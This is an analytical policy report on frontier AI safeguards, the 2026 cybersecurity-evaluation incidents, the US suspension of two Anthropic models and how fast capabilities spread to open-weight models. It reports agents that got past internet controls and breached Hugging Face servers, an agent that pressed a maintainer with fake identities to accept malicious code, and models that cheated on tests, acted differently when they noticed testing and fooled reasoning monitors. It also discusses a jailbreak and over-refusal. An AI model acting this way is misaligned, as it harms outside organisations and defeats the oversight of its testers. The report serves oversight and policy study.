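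Even in aviation, safety fixes sometimes come too late to prevent a second accident. In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia after its flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down, and 189 people died. Regulators allowed the type to keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019, before the fix was ready, a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing another 157 people. Regulators grounded the fleet only after this second crash.

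### Improving defences outside the model

People can also apply the cycle to whatever an attacker might target. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi and colleagues describe a version in which society identifies a risk, works out responses, puts them in place and begins again. A response can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware in hospitals, for example, police could pursue the gangs, hospitals could patch their computers, and backups could restore patients' records after an attack. A society is more resilient when it can go through this cycle quickly and reliably.

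Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, put resilience at the centre of AI policy. They argue that a model often lacks the context to recognise misuse. For example, a marketer and a fraudster may request the same persuasive email. An email provider that sees the message go to thousands of strangers has much more context for judging whether it is misuse. They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model.

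These defences have a great advantage over classifiers because they work whichever model the attacker uses, including a stolen one, but they are slow to put in place. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, which would give institutions time to adapt. Institutions may not have enough time if attackers gain new abilities every few months, and the slow patching of the flaws found through Project Glasswing supports this worry.

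UK AISI sees safeguards on models and resilience outside them as complementary, because strong safeguards on the leading models help create the adaptation buffer that Toner describes.

### Failures that nobody sees

The cycle works only if people notice failures, survive them and can repair them. Noticing them is hard, even for outside researchers who look for them. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

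Companies that do accept reports on chemical and biological weapons make researchers sign agreements that can keep the findings secret indefinitely, even after the flaw is fixed. Some secrecy is necessary because publishing a working jailbreak helps attackers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a limited period of secrecy and an independent clearinghouse that would notify every affected developer. They model the clearinghouse on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done this for ordinary software flaws since 1988. Anthropic's newer channel for cybersecurity jailbreaks already lets anyone submit a report without signing a secrecy agreement and tell other affected companies.

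Wrongly blocked requests can also go unnoticed, because users can complain about a mistaken block only if they know it happened. Fable 5 launched with a safeguard that limited its help with building frontier AI models and did not tell users it was doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that after criticism, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible, but warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

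Testing before release misses failures when a model behaves differently under test. UK AISI searched more than 2,700 records of its tests for signs that models were deliberately underperforming. It found none, but in a few cases models detected that they were being tested and acted differently. A model can also distort a test by cheating, which means reaching the answer in a way the testers didn't intend. In July 2026 UK AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Developers can partly make up for this by monitoring models in real use, but only after release.

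### Failures that nobody can repair or survive

Developers cannot repair copies of an open-weight model that others have already downloaded, and the model's safeguards may be weak even before anyone removes them. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

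One possible remedy is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous knowledge for anyone to extract. UK AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and reported in October 2026 that it was effective and selective, but might not last if someone trains the model further. The safety of open-weight models therefore depends mostly on testing before release and on defences outside the model.

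The cycle also fails if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Suppose a model creates a 1% chance of an engineered pandemic in its first year, and repairs halve that chance every year. The total risk over all years comes to about 2%, and half of it falls in the first year, before any repairs. Faster repairs would reduce only the risk in later years. Only testing the model before release or restricting who can use it can reduce the first-year risk.

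Developers can reply that they needn't wait for a disaster, because testers can look for weaknesses first, much as airlines now study ordinary flights for warning signs. They can also start strict and relax later. Anthropic did this with biology, and its early mistakes were mostly blocked homework questions rather than successful attacks. This is a good but incomplete answer, because each relaxation could open a gap that nobody notices, and a developer can start strict only if it recognises the danger before launch.

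### The 2026 testing incidents

In summer 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports a similar admission by Meta. The testers had reduced or switched off the safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the protections around public products did not apply. Some of the models were not yet public or never would be, so in those cases the harm came before the "release and monitor" stage of the cycle began.

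Agents at OpenAI got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, according to Axios. An internal team had noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. They repaired the affected system and restarted the tests, and within days agents had found new ways out. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot".

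Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The models were told that they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured. A fourth case, from January, came to light only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases of similar severity.

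UK AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the worst case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases it avoided harm only narrowly and relied on human vigilance.

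Researchers disagree about what needs fixing. Woodward and Rogoyski reject the popular description of OpenAI's models as rogue because it distracts from the people who disabled the safeguards and failed to isolate the tests. They see the problem mainly as one of containment, which any organisation can work on without owning a frontier model. Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own incidents. It changed its mind after rerunning parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real and finding that the model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

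Anthropic now describes the behaviour as reckless and its models' reasoning as biased, though it still believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. Developers should fix isolation first because it is quicker. But the next configuration error would undo that fix, so the model's own behaviour matters as well.

A defender of process improvement could point out that the organisations survived these failures, disclosed them publicly and changed their practices. UK AISI is adding monitors that can block an action during a test, and OpenAI is building more isolated test environments. Anthropic has added tests modelled on the incidents. In its reconstruction of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did about 30% of the time.

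Luck also played a part, since one of Anthropic's internal models stopped its attack when it recognised that the target was real, but carried on in most reruns. Anthropic also tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated. Newer models don't always behave better, either. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

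## What did the June 2026 suspension of two Claude models show?

In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of Anthropic's models because of a reported gap in their safeguards, and restored it 18 days later, after Anthropic closed the gap. The episode involved both restricting access and improving safety processes, so it gives some evidence of how the two approaches affect each other. The two sides still disagree about whether the gap was ever dangerous.

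### Three days on the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to partners in Project Glasswing. A source close to the company said that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and that officials had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning. Accounts of Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat",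 and would not describe the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. After that, Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to people abroad, foreigners in the United States who were not permanent residents, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The department also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Fable 5 was unavailable by about 10 p.m.

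Greenberg Traurig points out that many companies build such models into their own software, where a foreign employee or an automated agent can send requests without dealing with the model's developer. A nationality check at login would therefore not have solved the problem, because someone would have had to check those users too. The shutdown also took Mythos 5 away from the Glasswing partners, who had it for defensive work.

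### A licence requirement set by letter

Export controls usually work through published lists of goods and technologies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can also use an "is informed" letter to tell one company privately that it needs a licence for a particular item. The requirement starts at once, without public consultation. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing in July that no other department had reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require such a review.

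Lutnick cited two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other covers items at risk of reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. It is hard to see how the second power justifies an order against every foreigner, including Canadians. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for that.

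A harder legal question is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all. Export law applies most easily to the transfer of something, such as a chip or a file. Sending model weights abroad would be an export, and giving them to a foreign engineer in California would probably be a deemed export. But someone who uses Fable 5 never receives the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS had also treated remote use of cloud software as outside export law. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that House members thought existing law didn't cover it.

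The department could defend its order in at least two ways. One is to argue that access gives away the technology, because it lets a foreign laboratory attempt distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this with ordinary software, where giving a foreign national a finished program is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

Alternatively, the department could argue that some of the models' answers are controlled technology. The regulations cover information needed to develop or use certain controlled items, and Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, thinks in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this arguably includes a model's instructions for a cyberattack. This is the better argument, but it supports a narrower order than Lutnick's, which covered whole models rather than particular answers. Rozenshtein still considers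 the legal authority plausible.

No court has settled whether the government's legal theory is valid, so the government can try it again. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not voluntarily share their models with the government before release.

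### Two accounts of what Amazon found

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and still an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's version the next day. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the barrier between Fable 5 and the full hacking abilities of Mythos, a jailbreak he described as making a "cyber weapon" operable. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused.

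Other officials were harsher about the company. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

Concern about Chinese access may also have played a part. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The report relies on one unnamed person, and it was unclear which group was involved or how the White House knew. Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter with it. If the suspicion was correct, it was a much better reason for haste than Amazon's report. But the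 dispute ended with a better classifier on Fable 5, which would not keep out a group that already had access to Mythos. That makes it less likely that Chinese access was the main concern.

According to Anthropic, the technique mostly consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the flaws it had seen as minor and already known. In its later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7. Even the small Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the demonstration exploit.

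Kimi K2.7 is the most telling name on the list because it is a Chinese open-weight model, so no American order could withdraw it.

Anthropic had an interest in the result of this comparison, but it named the models, and both Amazon and the government had the original report, so either could have repeated the test. Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

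The comparison shows that weaker models could match what Amazon got out of Fable 5, but it doesn't show that Amazon got out everything the technique could reach. A technique can defeat a safeguard even if the person using it obtains little. Anthropic says this one reached only the probably harmless requests in the safety margin and exposed no ability unique to Mythos. That is plausible given the examples, but outsiders mostly have to rely on Anthropic's word.

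The two sides also applied different tests. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do and controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. The first test keeps controls rare, while the second could cover almost every frontier model. The second is easier to apply, though, because officials don't need to know what every other model in the world can do.

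Anthropic applied the first test to the jailbreak. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the level that Mythos had set. The official also seems to have used the first test, but on the whole model, as if its safeguards might fail completely. Someone who doesn't trust the safeguards will look at what Mythos can do without them rather than at what the jailbreak produced.

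### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of trusted partners, including their foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order makes sense only because the government could see exactly who would be using Mythos 5.

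Personal relations may also have mattered. People familiar with the talks said that sending Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown to meet Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background, reduced friction (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

Meanwhile, Anthropic worked with the government on the new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique almost every time but raises more false alarms. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, evaluated both the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

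Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), the letter tied this decision to three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

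Anthropic published a more detailed list of its own. For models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give government testers early access to the model and its safeguards, with staff to help them. It will tell officials about significant jailbreaks, let them test the fixes, and send them its reports on attackers before publication. It also promised computing power for government research. Some of this was already happening, since Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years.

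### GPT-5.6 and the question of permission

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month. It thought it might have to stagger the release, but did not expect the government to approve customers one by one. On 26 June, the same day trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

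OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access to the model at the government's request; this time there was no export order. The company objected to making such limits "the long-term default", partly because they kept the best tools from people defending computer systems. It judged the model better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out complete attacks. It planned to use the preview to learn whether the safeguards stopped misuse and still let legitimate users do their work.

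CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The public release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the limited one. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). This is some evidence that the review improved the product, although Altman had good reason to speak well of officials who could delay OpenAI's next release.

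When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI permission to proceed, a White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed out that Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out compulsory licensing of AI models. The order does rule that out. But OpenAI agreed to the limits two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's best models offline, and a company in that position can't easily refuse. One person familiar with the Anthropic order had already called it "a de-facto licensing regime".

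The GPT-5.6 case was still handled better for users, because nobody lost a model they already relied on and much of the testing took place before the public release. But it had the same weakness as the Anthropic order, because no published standard specified what OpenAI had to show or how long the review could last.

### A split among Trump's allies

Trump's advisers and allies were already arguing about such controls before the June order. TechCentral.ie (2026), citing Politico, described three camps among senior White House staff in May. Sacks favoured light regulation so that American companies could compete with China, and on 21 May he persuaded Trump by telephone to scrap an earlier version of the AI executive order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and a deputy, Emil Michael, wanted tighter limits on models like Mythos. Outside the White House, more than 60 Trump loyalists, including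 Steve Bannon, had urged the president to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Sacks defended the order against Anthropic. But after the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, he warned that the United States was departing from its strategy for winning the AI race "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reports. His positions are compatible if the order against Anthropic was an exception for a company that had refused to cooperate. Within two weeks, however, the government was also limiting OpenAI, which had cooperated from the start.

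Some investors and executives complained that policy was unpredictable. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supports clear regulation but told Axios that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". In Congress, Democrat Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Republican Keith Self questioned whether BIS needed more money for enforcement before Congress had looked at its policies.

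Some people also suspected that the order was a punishment. Earlier in 2026 the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic feared would include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection between that dispute and the June order, but Hegseth made the denial harder to believe by celebrating the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

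A desire for revenge may have made officials less patient with Anthropic, but it doesn't explain the whole policy. The Commerce Department issued the order, not Hegseth's department, and the government soon put limits on OpenAI too, though it had no such quarrel with that company.

In September, after the models were available again, the Commerce Department and the White House's technology policy office still disagreed, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026).

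### Needless, or what forced the repair?

On the public facts, the case against the restriction is strong. Weaker models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, and one of them could not be recalled. CAISI thought well of even the old safeguards, if Anthropic reports its view correctly. A government that recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak would probably soon have recalled them all. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, similarly argues that a rule demanding perfect safeguards may be incompatible with useful frontier models.

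Defenders of the restriction can point out that before the order, Anthropic argued that the finding was minor and kept the model online. Within 18 days of the order, the company had trained a new classifier and promised the government more access and information.

The order probably caused that repair, or at least made it happen much sooner. Anthropic considered the blocked behaviour routine defensive work, and users were already complaining that Fable 5 refused too much. Without the order, Anthropic would have had little reason to build a classifier that made the complaints worse.

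But a restriction can force a repair without making anyone much safer. If Kimi K2.7 finds the same flaws, an attacker blocked by the new classifier can use Kimi instead, while programmers fixing ordinary bugs get more false alarms. The promises about testing and information matter more, because they apply to future models whose abilities may have no substitute. It is less clear that the order was needed to obtain them, since OpenAI accepted government testing without one, although it already knew what had happened to Anthropic.

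Even someone who thinks Anthropic needed pressure to act can object to how much the government applied. The government could have shared its evidence and given the company several days to respond. Fable 5 already passed blocked requests to an older model, so Anthropic might have been able to send all cybersecurity work to that model while it fixed the classifier. Ninety minutes left little time to discuss these alternatives.

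The order's breadth also had drawbacks. It applied to foreign staff at Anthropic, some of whom, Rozenshtein notes, might have been needed to fix the problem. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that laboratories might become less open with the government about their models (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*).

The restriction looks out of proportion to the jailbreak that prompted it, though that judgement would change if the government published evidence that Amazon's technique reached further than Anthropic says, or that a Chinese group really had used Mythos. It worked as pressure because Anthropic hosts its models, is subject to US law and was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it strong reasons to settle quickly. The US government had no such leverage over the developer of Kimi K2.7.

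## How soon do restricted capabilities appear elsewhere?

As Kimi K2.7 illustrates, a capability that a government restricts may already exist, or may soon appear, in a model outside that government's control. How soon depends partly on how the other model gains the capability. Limiting who may use the restricted model can slow methods that require access to it, but has no effect on methods that don't.

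### Routes that bypass the restricted model

A rival can develop a restricted ability independently. Developers read the same research, buy similar chips and train on much of the same text, so they often reach an ability at about the same time. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability in all of the institute's testing. Anthropic had let only selected partners use Mythos Preview, so OpenAI had little chance to copy it before releasing GPT-5.5 the same month. To slow independent development, a government has to limit something the rival needs, such as advanced chips.

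Researchers also carry knowledge with them when they change jobs or countries. An engineer who remembers which training methods worked and which wasted time can be useful to a new employer without copying any files. Deemed-export rules can keep foreign staff away from a model, but they can't remove what those staff already know. The rules could even speed up the spread of knowledge if foreign researchers who can't use their employer's best model decide to leave. The United States already attracts fewer of these researchers. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports that the flow of AI talent into the country has fallen by 89%. Because that figure measures migration and not leaked knowledge, it is better evidence of where future models will come from than of how any past capability spread.

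When a developer releases a model's weights, everyone else gains access to its capabilities. A government can forbid its own companies to publish weights, but not foreign ones. A foreign release is often the decisive step for misuse, because even the developer then loses control over users.

### Routes that depend on reaching the model

To distill a hosted model, a copier needs many of its answers but not its weights. The copier also needs a reasonably good model of its own to start from, and it can copy only what the host releases. If a classifier blocks attack code, the copier collects few examples of it. A rule that bars the copier from using the hosted model stops it from collecting more answers, but the copier keeps those it already has.

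Resale gets around rules about who may be a customer. Someone who passes the checks can resell their access, or a proxy service can relay requests from many hidden users through its own accounts. In both cases, the host sees only the reseller's name and location. Identity checks make resale harder and more expensive, but stricter restrictions also let resellers charge more.

Even without a reseller, a host may not know who its customers are. Woodward and Rogoyski recount a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Anthropic's coding agent against about thirty organisations by falsely presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the attempted break-ins succeeded. Hosting the model did allow Anthropic to detect the campaign.

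Restricted capabilities appear elsewhere fastest when someone steals the model's weights, because the thief gets the full capability at once. Rules about who may send prompts don't stop an intruder in the data centre or a dishonest employee, so preventing theft depends on computer security. Restricting access helps only indirectly, by keeping the weights on fewer machines, and it also makes them more valuable to steal.

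### Kimi K3 in July 2026

The best public measurement of how much capability has spread is UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their results on 23 July.

They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to crash the program, then read and change its memory, and finally make it run any code the attacker likes. This last step, called arbitrary code execution, lets an attacker take over the target. The other test, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly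 20 hours.

| Result | GLM-5.2 (previous best open model) | Kimi K3 | Best closed US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws taken to arbitrary code execution | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 (the two best) |

The 76.2% comes from Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*.

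On these figures, Kimi K3 was clearly better than any earlier open-weight model and clearly worse than the leading closed models. For a government worried about attackers taking over browsers, the zero matters more than the 32%, because Kimi K3 could do much of the preparation but never finish. Its single complete attack on the simulated network is more worrying, because it showed that a model due for open release could, at least sometimes, break through a weakly defended company network without human help.

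The institutes tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have those safeguards switched on. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap for an ordinary criminal was therefore smaller than the table shows, and Kimi K3 may already have been the more useful tool for requests that a closed model's classifiers reliably block.

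The tests also had limits for every model in the table. V8 is only one piece of software, and the simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had deliberately left open. The institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it, so its overall rating is less certain than the others.

### Five months behind Mythos 5

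The July results were out of date within months. On 24 October Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro and said it had reduced the model's offensive hacking abilities, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Moonshot published the weights in November. In December the British institute found that the model was the first with open weights to perform about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks with stronger security (UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

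*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on a small corporate network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close. With so few attempts, these differences could easily be luck, but the results make a large American lead over Kimi on this kind of task unlikely. Whatever Moonshot removed did not keep Kimi below Mythos 5 in these tests. Each successful attack cost about $42 to run. The testers didn't need a jailbreak, because Kimi refused none of their requests.

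Anthropic had released Mythos 5 on 9 June, so the lag to open weights was about five months, slightly shorter than the six to twelve months Anthropic had forecast in June. By early December, however, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the institute's hardest network, which neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete.

### How much of this was copying?

Better checks on who uses American models would lengthen the lag if Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, but would mostly inconvenience customers if those developers would have reached the same abilities anyway. The White House issued a memorandum warning about distillation in April 2026, but an official warning can't show how much of a particular model's ability came from copying.

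The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weak results on exploits. This is plausible, because a developer training on a hosted American model's outputs could learn general programming but see few examples of finished attack code, which the host blocks. But a developer that had spent less effort on exploits would show the same pattern, and UK AISI and CAISI did not mention distillation in their assessment.

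DeepSeek's V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, provides another indirect clue. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, it looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on a wider set, including tests DeepSeek could not have seen, and found it closer to GPT-5, which was then eight months old. A model trained on a rival's answers might well do better on familiar tests than on new ones, but so might one that its developer had trained for those tests without copying anyone.

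Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic kept Mythos 5 from the general public, which makes direct copying of its attack skills less likely. But for most of that time Anthropic sold access to Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model. Fable 5's safeguards block attack code but not the planning and programming that an attack on a network also requires. On the public evidence, distillation probably helps some developers catch up faster, but nobody outside those companies can say by how many months.

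### Estimates of the capability lag

Several groups estimate how soon restricted capabilities appear elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research group, scores models on an index that combines many benchmarks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* describes a separate index that covers only hacking. The two government institutes run their own tests.

| Source | Who trails whom | Abilities | Lag |
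|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese models behind US models, since 2023 | General | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight models behind closed ones, from January 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro behind US models, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro behind closed models, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
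| Barry | GLM-5.3 behind closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The British institute had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so the gap had narrowed by July 2026. In December the institute judged that the gap had stayed roughly the same since July.

These estimates don't all measure the same thing. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, but some Chinese developers keep their strongest models closed, so a lag between countries isn't the same as a lag between open and closed models. The choice of tests matters too, as DeepSeek's two-month and eight-month results show. Even within UK AISI's own testing, GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks that each required a particular skill, but nearly seven months behind on The Last Ones, where a model has to keep a plan going over many steps.

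Turning scores into months takes another judgement. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimates each model's ability (θ) and each task's difficulty (δ) from the pattern of successes and failures, then rescales the abilities into a rating. GPT-5.5 rated 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. With that gap, GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half. To estimate the lag, CAISI draws one trend line through the leading American models and another through the leading Chinese models, then measures the time between them.

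Without trend lines, the estimated lag depends on which older model is used for comparison, because companies release models months apart. The commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that using the nearest weaker frontier model overstates the lag, while using the nearest stronger one understates it. In Epoch's data, for example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, released in August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released in November 2025). Its lag is therefore more than eight months measured from GPT-5's release, or five months from Gemini 3 Pro's. The margin of error on Kimi K2.6's score, from 148.4 to 159.3, includes both other models' scores.

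The gap between models can also look much smaller in benchmark scores than in time. The Next Web reports Stanford's estimate that the best American models lead the best Chinese ones by only 2.7%. Many benchmarks are now too easy to separate good models. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished programming test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

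Together, these estimates suggest that the capabilities of recent models appear elsewhere after roughly four to eight months. The estimates are not a reliable guide to any single dangerous ability, which may appear earlier or later than the average. They also count from a model's release, so if a company had the ability two months before release and let defenders use it then, the defenders had two more months.

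### Cheap models and resold accounts

Attackers can use AI effectively before open-weight models match the frontier. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. It attributed the lower cost of these attacks mostly to freely available attack software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets software send requests to a hosted model, so the resellers were selling access to models that someone else runs.

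Some attack software directs an AI model through the stages of a break-in. It was written for people who test their own organisation's defences. The most prominent example, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups use it.

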